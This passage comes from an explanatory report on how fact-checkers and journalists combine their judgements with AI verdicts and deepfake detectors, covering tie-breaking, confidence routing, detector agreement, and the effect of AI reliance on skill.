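The gain came from how each method settles disagreements. When the AI was right, advised people who had started out wrong switched only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers chose the correct answer only 47% of the time. Tie-breakers still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

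These rates can be applied to the earlier example of 100 claims, in which the fact-checker and the AI are both right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, and only the fact-checker is right on 10:

- With AI advice, she would get about 60 + 0.34 × 20 + 0.80 × 10 = 75 right.
- With a tie-breaker, the total would be about 60 + 0.71 × 20 + 0.47 × 10 = 79.
- The AI alone would get 80.

Separate judgements can thus be better than advice and still no better than the AI alone. Berger and colleagues give a formula for simple cases, in which everyone's mistakes are independent and the two people are equally accurate. If *h* is a person's accuracy and *a* is the AI's, then:

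accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The others cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. Rearranging the formula gives the condition for beating the AI alone:

*a* ÷ (1 − *a*) < [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)]²

If people are right 70% of the time, the method beats the AI alone only while the AI is less than about 84% accurate. If they are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 94%. These limits are usually lower when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, because a tie-breaker is more likely to repeat the AI's error. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, no one else looks at the case.

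A newsroom could improve accuracy by having its best fact-checker settle disagreements. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, the least accurate people gained 17 points in accuracy, compared with receiving AI advice, when one of the most accurate people did this. The method is less suitable when people know almost nothing about the task. When judging fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Showing people the AI's label and its accuracy rate beat separate judgements by 6 points.

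### Sending the doubtful cases to people

With a tie-breaker, at least one person still has to judge every claim. Routing saves their time for the claims on which they are likely to do better than the AI. The simplest version works like this:

1. The AI gives a verdict and its confidence.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
3. Otherwise, one or more people judge the claim, and the system uses their answer.

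The improvement over using the AI alone is:

share of claims sent to people × (people's accuracy on those claims − the AI's accuracy on them)

People can improve the results even if they are less accurate than the AI overall, as long as they are more accurate on the claims they receive. Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on all 1,918 sentences in their set. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single raters and 80.6% for the majority answer of several raters. With a threshold of 62%, the 280 doubtful sentences described earlier, or 15% of the total, went to people. On those sentences, the majority answer was 10.8 points more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%), so routing them to people raised overall accuracy by about 0.15 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

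Showing raters the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised the total to the 91.3% mentioned earlier. This is one of the clearest results in which people and AI together did better than either alone, on a task where the AI was better than people overall.

Routing cases to people works only if two conditions hold. The AI's confidence must be reasonably well calibrated, or at least lower where it is more likely to be wrong, or people will receive the wrong cases. People's mistakes must also differ from the AI's. In this experiment, sentences that were difficult for the AI were also harder for people, but people's accuracy fell less. If the same sentences had been equally hard for both, there would have been no group of cases on which people did better.

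A newsroom would probably gain less than Google DeepMind did, because several people rated each sentence in DeepMind's study, while a newsroom may have one person per claim. If raters were as accurate as single raters in the display experiment described earlier, routing would be about 88.7% accurate without help and 89.6% with quotations. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they tested it, which tends to inflate the result. However, routing was more accurate than the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the basic finding does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

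Practice may explain part of the further gain to 91.3%, because the raters who saw quotations worked later and many had already taken part. In the next round, when quotations no longer helped the practised raters, routing cases to raters without any AI help reached 90.3%. Displays with the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. The evidence therefore supports routing more strongly than it supports any particular display.

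Routing also doesn't correct mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. The published figures imply that about 125 of the 1,638 verdicts accepted without human review were wrong. At 91.3% accuracy, those would be about three-quarters of all remaining errors. Reducing that number would require a better AI, a better confidence score, or another reason to send a case to a person, such as the harm an error would cause. For example, a newsroom should have someone check an accusation of fraud even if the AI is 99% confident.

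Cohen and colleagues found a similar benefit from routing on their visual puzzles. They accepted the AI's answer if it gave its top option a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when participants made every decision. But they calculated the routed accuracy afterwards, from the answers of 20 people who had already seen the AI's probabilities, so it is weaker evidence than the DeepMind experiment.

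### The case for starting with AI

Caulfield argues that AI should now do the first check on everything. Caulfield tuned the AI agent on a couple of hundred examples before the overnight run in November 2026 described earlier. The 82 photographs came from the social media site X and included genuine and fake pictures, some with false captions.

One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent could not read SynthID watermarks, so it searched for other evidence. It identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found an announcement that this edition would reach North American shops in June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. Another post claimed that the wrestler and actor John Cena had gone out in a red floral dress. The agent found the original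 photograph, which showed him in a checked miniskirt on a film set in Melbourne, and matched the two images by the paper in his hand and the vehicles behind him.

These examples make a good case for AI-first checking because finding the evidence is much harder than confirming it. Few people would think to look up the release date of an Xbox game, but anyone can read the announcement once they have the link. A fact-checker who formed her own opinion first might search for an hour and still miss the announcement. Routing cases by the AI's confidence would also save her less time, since she would have to research every doubtful case from scratch.

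Caulfield reports no errors in the 82 checks, but does not report comparing them systematically with known answers. A couple of cases lacked watermark checks, which Caulfield had to add by hand, taking about thirty seconds. Many of the other checks drew on older fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. This is sensible, but it means the agent and the person reviewing its work could both repeat an old mistake.

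Someone also has to answer for what a newsroom publishes, and Berger and colleagues note that people, unlike algorithms, can be held legally and ethically accountable. But the human validation that Caulfield calls for could take a long time. At ten minutes each, 82 checks would take nearly 14 hours. A fact-checker who had to approve them all in one morning would be nominally accountable but wouldn't have time to find the mistakes.

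AI-first checking is also riskier where the evidence is mixed or missing. On a standard set of real claims, Churina and colleagues' system had an F1 score of 0.80 for refuted claims but only 0.23 for claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. The other systems they compared scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on the latter. In the *FYI* study, the data could not settle one of the claims. The automatic check never detected this, while participants did in three of their five verdicts. A system that has to label such a claim "true" or "false" may also assign high confidence to its answer, in which case routing by confidence alone would not send the claim to a person.

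Most of these objections apply to the AI's verdict, while the best argument for starting with AI is its ability to find evidence. A tool could therefore gather documents overnight but hide its verdict until the fact-checker has recorded her own. If the two verdicts agree on an ordinary claim, she can publish. If they disagree, or if no document settles the claim, a colleague can look at it. This would keep most of the time saved on searching, although the AI would still influence her through the evidence it selected. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence.

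### When the AI is better than most users

Many of the systems in these experiments are now old, and their high error rates make an AI-first design look worse than it would with a system that was right 95% of the time.

Suppose that people who are right 70% of the time on their own use an AI that is right 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent of the AI's. If they judged first and then responded to advice at the rates Berger and colleagues found, they would be right about 79% of the time, or 89% with a tie-breaker, both well below the AI's 95%. People might follow an AI more readily if they knew it was that accurate. But the tie-breaker method would improve on the AI only if people were right at least 81% of the time without help. With an AI this accurate, requiring an unaided human judgement on every claim would be slow and often harmful.

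The finding that people struggle to tell good AI answers from bad ones is more likely to carry over to more accurate tools. Telling them apart may even become harder as errors become rarer and more plausible. The loss from working in steps is also more likely to carry over, because a method that makes people reject correct answers causes more mistakes when more of the answers are correct.

The future of routing is harder to predict. A better AI leaves fewer cases on which people can help, and the 1.6-point gain in the DeepMind experiment came with an AI that was wrong on about one sentence in eight. But people can also improve. In the later round of that experiment, single raters were right on 82.7% of sentences, up from 75.1%, and routing still did better than either the AI or the raters alone. A specialist with access to the council's staff may also know things that searching would not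 reveal. The best reason to send her a claim may then be its subject or a lack of public evidence, even if the AI is confident.

A newsroom can test whether its fact-checkers still improve accuracy by having them judge a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's verdicts. The sample should include some claims on which the AI was confident. A colleague who does not know which answers came from the AI can then investigate every disagreement, along with a few cases of agreement to look for shared mistakes. If the AI is right in nearly all the disagreements about routine claims, the fact-checkers' time is better spent on other work. If the fact-checkers are consistently right about local budgets, those claims should go to them regardless of the AI's confidence score.

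## How journalists and fact-checkers use the tools

Most participants in the experiments described so far were crowdworkers, and professionals may use the same tools differently. Two studies observed journalists making decisions with an AI tool, one in a controlled experiment and the other in a role-playing game. Much of the other evidence comes from interviews. Interviews can reveal needs that an experimenter would not think of, but they depend on people describing their own work accurately.

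### Journalists and crowdworkers with the same AI

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 27 journalists with 406 crowdworkers. Participants saw eight news items about crime, the environment and gender, taken from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. They rated how truthful each item was, saw an AI's rating of it and could then change their own.

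The AI was a simulation. Its ratings were right for six items, but it rated one true story as fake and one fake story as true. The researchers chose clear-cut stories for these two errors so that people would find them easier to notice. Each participant used one of three versions of the screen:

- the AI's rating, with the article's source and date
- the same, plus a readability level and coloured highlights on emotional passages and on statements worth checking
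- the same as the first version, plus a short written explanation

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 75% | |
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowdworkers and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. The journalists' gain of one point could easily be due to chance. They had little room to improve, since they already judged about 88% of items correctly and the AI was less accurate than they were. The AI might have helped them more if it had been more accurate or the stories had been harder.

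Crowdworkers did best with the written explanations, which brought them close to the journalists' accuracy. The journalists' accuracy did not clearly depend on the version they used. The experiment was too small to show that explanations don't help journalists, though other researchers cite this result as evidence that they don't. Only seven to ten journalists used each version, and the paper's text and table give different numbers. If the journalists' judgements were independent, the difference in accuracy between two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

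People also wrote the explanations, drawing partly on summaries from fact-checking sites. Schmitt and colleagues describe them as an idealised version of what an AI might produce in future. The experiment therefore can't show how journalists respond to a real model's explanations, including fluent explanations for wrong answers.

The researchers measured reliance by how far each person moved towards the AI's rating, which is similar to the weight of advice described earlier. Both groups moved less towards the AI when it was wrong, and journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did. Journalists also distinguished more sharply between right and wrong ratings. Their reliance was 0.92 to 1.26 standard deviations lower on the two mislabelled stories than on other kinds of story, compared with 0.65 to 1.05 for crowdworkers.

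Even so, the journalists' accuracy on the two mislabelled stories seems to have fallen after they saw the AI's ratings. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, but it doesn't show in their average accuracy, which hardly changed. For example, if their accuracy fell by nine points on those two stories, it must have risen by a little over four points on the other six. If they had responded in the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by nearly four points overall.

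It is not clear why journalists resisted the wrong ratings better than crowdworkers did. Schmitt and colleagues point to media literacy, which they measured by asking people to rate their own skills. They write that journalists scored significantly higher, but their table shows an average of 5.67 out of 7 for journalists and 5.73 for crowdworkers. The journalists may have had knowledge or checking habits that the questionnaire did not measure.

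The trust questionnaires were also a poor guide to behaviour. At the end of the study, journalists reported slightly more trust in the AI than crowdworkers did (5.21 against 5.10), although they had followed its errors less. Explanations made journalists trust the system more and rate it as more useful, but did not clearly improve their accuracy.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) evidently uses the same data as the earlier paper, although it appears to report a second experiment. Both papers describe 600 recruits and 167 exclusions, and four of their test statistics match exactly. The later paper is therefore not independent confirmation, but it adds participants' answers to open questions. When asked how they judge an article's reliability, participants mentioned the source's reputation in about 69% of answers. Those who saw only the AI's rating were more likely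 to ask how the AI had reached its score (20.3%) than those who saw highlights (10.0%) or written explanations (8.3%). Since nearly all the participants were crowdworkers, these answers reveal little about what professionals want.

### A role-playing game about breaking news

A working reporter can also phone the person in a video, look for witnesses or decide not to publish. Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, studied these choices with a game modelled on Dungeons & Dragons. A researcher describes a situation, the player chooses what to do, and the researcher reports the consequences. Twenty-four American journalists played breaking-news scenarios in which they had to verify videos. They could use DeFake, a deepfake detector the team had developed for journalists.

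In South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*, the reporter Scott Morgan describes playing an early version during the 2020 American election campaign. In the first scenario, a colleague shows him a video post from Elon Musk's real account in which Musk announces that he is stepping down as head of Tesla. Morgan tried to call Musk, Tesla's office and an imaginary contact at the company, but nobody could confirm the news. He then found that the supposed successor's account had published only one post.

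Meanwhile the announcement kept spreading. Instead of publishing the story as real or fake, Morgan waited and posted a note that his newsroom was looking into it. A new post on Musk's account then said that someone had hacked the account. Morgan ran a story about the hack, though he still hadn't reached anyone at Tesla who could confirm it. In two later scenarios, DeFake rated the videos as probably fake, and Morgan also thought the circumstances looked suspicious.

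Journalists in the full study worked in a similar order, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). They began with ordinary checks, such as contacting established sources, and tended to turn to the detector when they ran into obstacles, including a lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact.

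How journalists treated the detector's result depended on what they already believed. A few relied on it too much, especially when it matched their first impression. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) adds that they also relied on it too much when other checks were inconclusive. When the detector contradicted their other checks, journalists often became less certain. Some began to doubt steps they had already taken and to suspect other characters in the scenario.

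A wrong result can therefore do harm even if the journalist doesn't accept it. Suppose Port Ellery's fact-checker has confirmed with two residents that a video of a flooded street is genuine, and a detector then rates it 90% likely to be AI-generated. She might start to wonder whether the residents are lying. A tool could reduce this risk by letting her record what she has established and how before she runs the detector. She could then compare the result with her recorded evidence instead of rethinking the whole check from memory.

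Reporters on deadline may not be able to verify a recording from its context, although Sohrawardi argues that journalists can verify any piece of information this way and that a detector only makes it faster. In January 2024, a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks in a private conversation. The principal denied it, and several local outlets reported that the recording was unverified. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the police consulted two forensic experts and the FBI, and officials did not announce that the recording was fake until late April. Reporters have the most reason to want a detector in cases like this, when they also have the fewest other ways to notice that it is wrong.

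The case also shows the risk of checking less thoroughly when a story seems minor. A recording of a school principal might not have seemed likely to have a high political impact, but the principal received death threats.

The team later ran the game with journalists in Bangladesh too. Across the two countries, time pressure, the story's likely impact and explicit suspicions all affected how journalists used the tool. The researchers also observed automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

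The game recorded what journalists did, which makes it better evidence of behaviour than an interview, but no real story was at stake. Players also had reason to expect fakes, and Morgan admitted that knowing some of the material would be false made it easier to be suspicious. On an ordinary day, journalists may be less suspicious and may never think to open the detector. The researchers still advised caution, because of the over-reliance, about releasing detectors until journalists understood their limits better. Sohrawardi recommends that developers describe the best and worst conditions for using a tool, including problems such as poor lighting and heavy compression.

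### What fact-checkers ask for at each step

Developers don't always find out what journalists need. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, which draws on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, reports that developers build many deepfake checkers without involving journalists. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals, whose requests were clear and often modest. The table matches these requests to the four steps of a fact-check, with invented examples for the Port Ellery claim.

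| Step | What fact-checkers want to know | What a tool could display |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a claim | Why the tool picked it | "Contains a percentage and names a public body" |
| Finding evidence | Where it searched, with which terms, and why a source is relevant and credible | "Searched the council's website for 'drainage' and 'budget'. Found the accounts for both years." |
| Reaching a verdict | Which evidence led to the verdict, and what remains in doubt | "Spending fell by 4%. The accounts do not show whether this includes emergency repairs." |
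| Writing it up | Steps that readers can repeat | "Open the accounts, go to page 112 and compare the two drainage totals." |

Few of the journalists and fact-checkers thought much about how tools choose claims, but a Nigerian journalist had worked out his own theory of Full Fact's system for live debates. He noticed that it picked out sentences with figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". This understanding was enough for him because he could see each sentence the tool picked out and decide for himself whether it was worth checking.

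The journalists and fact-checkers wanted a tool's evidence to meet the same standards as their own research. The director of a Polish organisation said that he checks whether a dataset answers the question, covers the right period and uses a sound method, and whether anyone has processed it since. A tool that showed only a publisher's credibility score would leave most of those questions unanswered. An American journalist said that she would click through to every source to check that it supported what the AI had written.

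They mostly wanted transparency about the search, and less about the inner workings of the model. The same American journalist had used a tool whose developers explained it with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She appreciated the openness but could not understand the paper. She would rather have read that the tool had searched a person's posts from the last 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords, which is a search a journalist can repeat.

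A list of this kind helps only if it accurately records what the software did. Three interviewees would have accepted a simplified explanation that did not match the tool's inner workings, as long as readers could follow it. The American journalist worried that an AI might make up the description of its method as well as its answer. Developers can largely avoid this problem by having ordinary software log the tool's searches and the pages it opens, instead of relying on the language model to describe them afterwards.

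Opinions differed most on confidence figures. Several interviewees did not know how tools calculated them. The Polish director asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker said that a figure of 70% with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason, for instance that the data came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted, which he could then investigate.

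Professionals said they wanted explanations of uncertainty, but these may not improve their decisions. Warren and colleagues later tested such explanations on 208 crowdworkers, as described earlier, and found no clear effect on reliance. Fact-checkers might make better use of them because they know how to follow up a doubtful source, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

Sometimes the evidence needed to check a claim does not exist yet. A Ukrainian journalist who could not verify a figure asked environmental experts whether it was realistic. An AI tool can't replace that conversation, but it could identify the missing fact and suggest who might know it. When nobody knew, some interviewees abandoned the claim, while others published it as unproven because readers benefit from learning that a popular belief has no good data behind it. A tool for professionals therefore needs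 to include "unproven" among its verdicts and list where it searched.

For video and audio, another Polish fact-checker asked for timestamps and screenshots of the moments that looked manipulated. She could check these herself and show them to readers, so they would not have to trust her or the detector blindly.

### When several tools agree

Five of the ten interviewees said they cross-checked results, for example by comparing several AI tools or looking for a better copy of the same video. Fact-checkers sensibly cross-check human sources too. But two detectors, like two newspapers, can agree because they relied on the same thing, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

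Suppose a fact-checker is 50% sure that a picture is fake. A detector that flags 80% of fakes and 20% of genuine pictures then flags it. She should now be 80% sure. If a second, equally good detector also flags the picture, she should be 94% sure, provided the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, she should stay at 80%.

Detectors share mistakes because their developers train them on similar collections of fakes, so the same unfamiliar fakes can fool several of them. Many older fakes came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are good at realistic faces, while image generators such as Midjourney use a different method called diffusion. GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations, describes a tool that seemed to recognise GAN faces well but classed a Midjourney picture as likely to show a real person. Several tools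 trained mostly on GAN pictures could all have made that mistake. A forger can also cause shared mistakes deliberately. The Columbia Journalism Review describes filters that smooth out unnatural textures, which several detectors may use to identify fakes.

Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of fakes. If their mistakes were independent, only about 8 fakes in 1,000 would get past all three. But if 150 of the 1,000 came from a new generator that none of the detectors could recognise, at least 150 would get past all three, even though each detector could still have a 20% miss rate overall. A fact-checker who treated three "no AI detected" results as near-certain proof of authenticity would then publish many more fakes than she expected.

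The same applies to a person's own suspicion. The Indian fact-checker whose 50% suspicion grew after a detector agreed said this was partly because of the tool's confidence score. That may have been reasonable, since a decent detector provides evidence. But he also said that waxy textures used to give such pictures away. If a waxy face had made him suspicious and the detector had reacted to the same texture, he would have counted one clue twice. Some players of the role-playing game relied too much on the detector in a situation like the one he described, although nobody checked whether he was right.

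A better cross-check uses a different kind of evidence. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, describes newsroom verification as a combination of checks. Journalists look for the first post and trace how it spread, examine the file's metadata, test whether sound, lighting and lip movements are consistent with each other, and compare the scene with independent material. A book by two of the game's developers, Andrea Hickerson and Matthew Wright, also teaches journalists to combine editorial judgement, source checks and technical tools, according to the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026).

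Showing several detectors on one screen, as Milner and colleagues' Verification Assistant can, saves journalists time but does not make the results independent. A designer could group detectors that use the same method or training data and count each group once. If the developers don't disclose the training data, the tool should display a notice that the results may not be independent.

### Generative AI in fact-checking organisations

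Fact-checkers can use a chatbot at almost any stage of their work, whereas a detector performs one narrow task. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 29 professionals from 28 organisations that operate in 41 countries. Their use of generative AI ranged from chatting with existing models to building in-house systems and chatbots that check claims for the public. Across the organisations, interviewees described the models as assistants to people and set limits on what they would automate.

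They also reported persistent problems with invented information, uncertain answers and sources that were hard to trace. If a chatbot correctly states that Port Ellery's drainage spending fell by 4% but can't identify the document, someone still has to find the council's accounts and check the figure before publishing. The chatbot may have saved some time by suggesting what to look for.

The Polish director whom Warren and colleagues interviewed used a customised version of ChatGPT more safely, by uploading large documents and asking it questions about them. He had already chosen the source, so the model only had to find the passage, and he could compare its answer with the file. Fact-checkers can already use this method with little risk if the tool gives page numbers and they check those pages. A model can still miss an important passage, which is harder to notice than a wrong quotation.

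He also used ChatGPT to look for weak points in his own arguments. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the person makes the judgement and the AI reviews it. Its suggestions may prevent errors, and rejecting a bad one takes a few minutes.

Some of the scepticism in these interviews comes from experience with weak tools. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which professional journalists found that an automated system classified only 59% of claims correctly and that just 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. A fact-checker who gave up on AI after using such a system would now have good reason to try again.

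The Polish director said colleagues took pride in not using ChatGPT, partly because its developers had trained it on journalists' work without paying them. Where this norm exists, some journalists may keep quiet about using AI, and interviews would then understate how much they rely on it. A newsroom that wants to measure that reliance should check its tools' logs, with staff agreement, as well as asking staff. In the February 2026 survey described earlier, only about one organisation in twenty used no AI, so the stigma may have weakened since the 2024 interviews.

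The people Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed had noticed that audiences increasingly ask chatbots directly to check claims. This means some fact-checking organisations compete with the tools they use. It also gives them a reason to publish evidence in a form that chatbots can find and cite.

### Languages, budgets and editors

A tool's average accuracy may mean little to a fact-checker who works in a language it handles badly. Half of Warren and colleagues' interviewees worked with languages other than English or with non-Western accents and said that many tools were less reliable on this material. Bozkurt and colleagues heard the same complaint in 2026. According to *Digital manipulation*, an opinion article in Prothom Alo, most deepfake detectors do not work well in Bangla. A journalist in Bangladesh who uses a detector under time pressure therefore takes a bigger risk than an American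 colleague who does the same.

Local tools can help. An Argentinian fact-checker said that a transcription tool made in Argentina "worked awesomely". In 2024, two other interviewees had noticed that deepfakes in languages other than English were cruder and easier to spot, but generators have improved greatly since then. Developers should report accuracy separately for each language and accent they have tested, and name any they have not tested.

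Small organisations often can't afford the better tools. The Nigerian journalist said his organisation could not pay for the premium features of tools that find claims in live debates. But organisations that depend on free tools have little control over whether those tools stay available. Some interviewees used CrowdTangle, a social media monitoring tool that Meta closed in August 2024, shortly after the interviews. A fact-check that relies on a free online detector should include a saved copy of the result, since readers may not be able to run the same test later.

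Editorial review is the main protection that professionals have and most of the public lacks. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before it publishes an article. One American journalist fact-checked a single story about seven times, once for each new draft. This kind of review could catch a mistake that one person accepted from an AI.

A second review works only if the reviewer can examine the evidence. If an editor sees only the same "97% AI-generated" score as the fact-checker, her agreement adds no more than running the detector again. The fact-checker should give her the evidence, the search terms and a note of which steps relied on AI, but withhold the detector's score until she has formed her own view. A freelancer without an editor could ask a colleague to review the most serious claims in the same way, such as an accusation that someone faked a video.

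## What practice does to skill and reliance

The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment already judged most items correctly, and help that improved crowdworkers' accuracy barely improved theirs. Someone who uses a verification tool every day may gradually become more like those journalists. But nearly all the experiments described so far tested people once, so they can't show whether a display that helps on the first day still helps in the third month.

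With practice, users may get better at the task and have less to gain from the tool. They may learn where it fails, such as when a detector gives high scores to compressed images, and overrule it in those cases. They may also stop opening the evidence after the tool has been right fifty times in a row. The first two changes make reliance more appropriate and the third makes it less so, and all three can happen to the same person.

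### Practised raters at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues ran a later round of their experiment with the same pool of paid raters, who by then had more practice, some of it on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Single raters without AI help were right on 82.7% of the 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, they were right on 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the first display experiment.

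Without help, practised raters were 74.1% accurate on these sentences, slightly better than the 73.3% earlier raters had reached with quotations. Quotations no longer made a clear difference. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence figure, lowered practised raters' accuracy to 70.0%. When the confidence figure was left out, the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

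Less practised raters had scored 69.8% with nearly the same display, so the display seems to have cancelled out most of the benefit of practice. One likely reason is that the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. As people become more accurate on their own, wrong verdicts can turn more of their correct answers into mistakes, and right verdicts have fewer mistakes to correct.

Jain and colleagues compared averages for the pool of raters and did not follow individuals, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving. Memory of the sentences probably explains little of the improvement, since raters typically judged only a few dozen of them in each experiment.

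### Four weeks with a chatbot

A study at the MIT Media Lab followed the same people over time and found no such improvement. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain for three sessions, two weeks apart. Of these, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 who failed attention checks, which left 67. In each session, participants:

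1. judged four news pictures with headlines, two real and two AI-generated, without help
2. discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again
3. judged four new items without help.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, before and after the chatbot | +21.3 points on average |
| Unaided at the start of the session, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 points, possibly due to chance |
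| Unaided on new items after the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 points |

The 21-point gain is fairly safe to attribute to the chatbot, because it compares the same people's answers to the same items before and after the conversation. But Rani and colleagues had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Participants who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, which was nearly always the right choice. Participants therefore had almost no chance to learn when to overrule the chatbot.

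The 15.3-point decline is about 0.6 of an item out of four, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it was on fake items, where accuracy fell by roughly 26 points over the four weeks. Accuracy on real items did not improve, as it should have if people had only become more inclined to answer "real", so they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones.

The cause of the decline is much less clear, because no comparison group did the same sessions without the chatbot. People may also have been bored, or made less effort at the end of a 40-minute session once the study had lost its novelty. Scores at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, and the true change in those could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 2. The study gives good evidence that 12 conversations with a persuasive chatbot did not teach people to spot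 fakes, but only weak evidence that the chatbot damaged a skill they already had.

The paper measures the 15-point decline from the last part of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot, to the last part of the week-4 session. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* instead describes the decline as "compared to before the study started".

Some participants thought they were improving. Eighteen of the 67 began as sceptics and later credited the AI with teaching them. One of them complained in the first session that the chatbot cited no sources, but said in week 4 that it had taught them to cross-check credible sources. The accuracy figures cover all 67 people, so they don't show whether these 18 got worse. Rani and colleagues classed another 14 as having become more passive. The groups are loosely defined, since the paper quotes one participant as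 an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The MIT study measured its 15-point decline right after people had used the chatbot, whereas DeepMind's unaided raters worked in a separate experiment. It is fairer to compare DeepMind's rise of about 8 points with the result from the start of each MIT session, an uncertain fall of about 7 points.

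People in the two studies also practised different things. DeepMind's unaided raters took a tutorial on the task, then searched the web and weighed sources, which is a skill people can improve. The MIT participants judged a picture and a headline, and convincing AI-generated pictures may contain few clues that people can learn to spot. When participants discussed an item with the chatbot, it supplied most of the reasons, though finding those reasons themselves might have taught them something. They also judged only 24 new items unaided during the month.

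No experiment has varied these conditions separately, but studies of other tasks have included the comparison group that the MIT study lacked. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned 349 people to solve fraction problems with an AI assistant and 318 to work without one. After the assistant was removed, the people who had used it did worse on three more problems and gave up more often than the control group. The control group had a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared at the same moment, so the change of screen is unlikely to explain the result.

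*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could choose to ask for AI help. Those who never asked improved with practice. Once help was no longer available, they solved 3.86 items a minute, compared with 3.42 for people who had used it, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. People's scores while using AI also overstated how well they did later on their own. This finding is more useful for a newsroom, because an editor who has seen only a reporter's AI-assisted checks could overestimate how well the reporter works without AI.

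### Seeing the same deepfakes twice

Practice might teach people more if they found out which of their answers were right. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this with 110 crowdworkers. Each person judged 40 videos, half of them deepfakes, and learned after each judgement whether the video was real or fake. They then judged the same 40 videos in a new order, and repeated the procedure with a second set.

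| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.3% → 68.0% | 59.5% → 68.2% |
| Fakes judged real | 49.0% → 38.8% | 53.4% → 38.6% |
| Real videos judged fake | 24.5% → 25.2% | 27.6% → 25.1% |

These gains are small, given that participants had already seen the answers and could have scored 100% by remembering them. Participants corrected about half of their mistakes, but also changed 18% to 20% of their correct answers to wrong ones. They were also overconfident, with average confidence 12 to 13 points above their accuracy. Hashmi and colleagues had no group without feedback, so they can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing the videos again.

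The experiment was not designed to test whether people could apply what they had learned to new videos, but the order of the two sets gives some indication. Everyone had at least 40 rounds of feedback on the first set before starting the second, yet they started the second at 59.5%, below the 63.3% they had scored as beginners. The second set may have been harder, but these results show no sign that being told 20 times that a video is fake teaches people to recognize fakes.

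Feedback for fact-checkers should therefore include the reason. Port Ellery's fact-checker would learn very little from being told only that she was wrong and the photograph was genuine. Adding that a news report from another city had used it three years ago would remind her to search for earlier copies next time.

### Questions instead of answers

A tool can also make people do some of the reasoning themselves. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of turning AI explanations into questions. They had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People who got questions from the AI recognised more of the flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback.

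For the Port Ellery claim, an explanation might be "False, because £4.8 million is only 4% less than £5.0 million." A question might be "Spending fell from £5.0 million to £4.8 million. What percentage is that?" The reader gets the same evidence but has to work out the answer herself. However, the AI in the experiment was always right, and the result covers people only while they had its help, so it doesn't show that they reasoned better afterwards.

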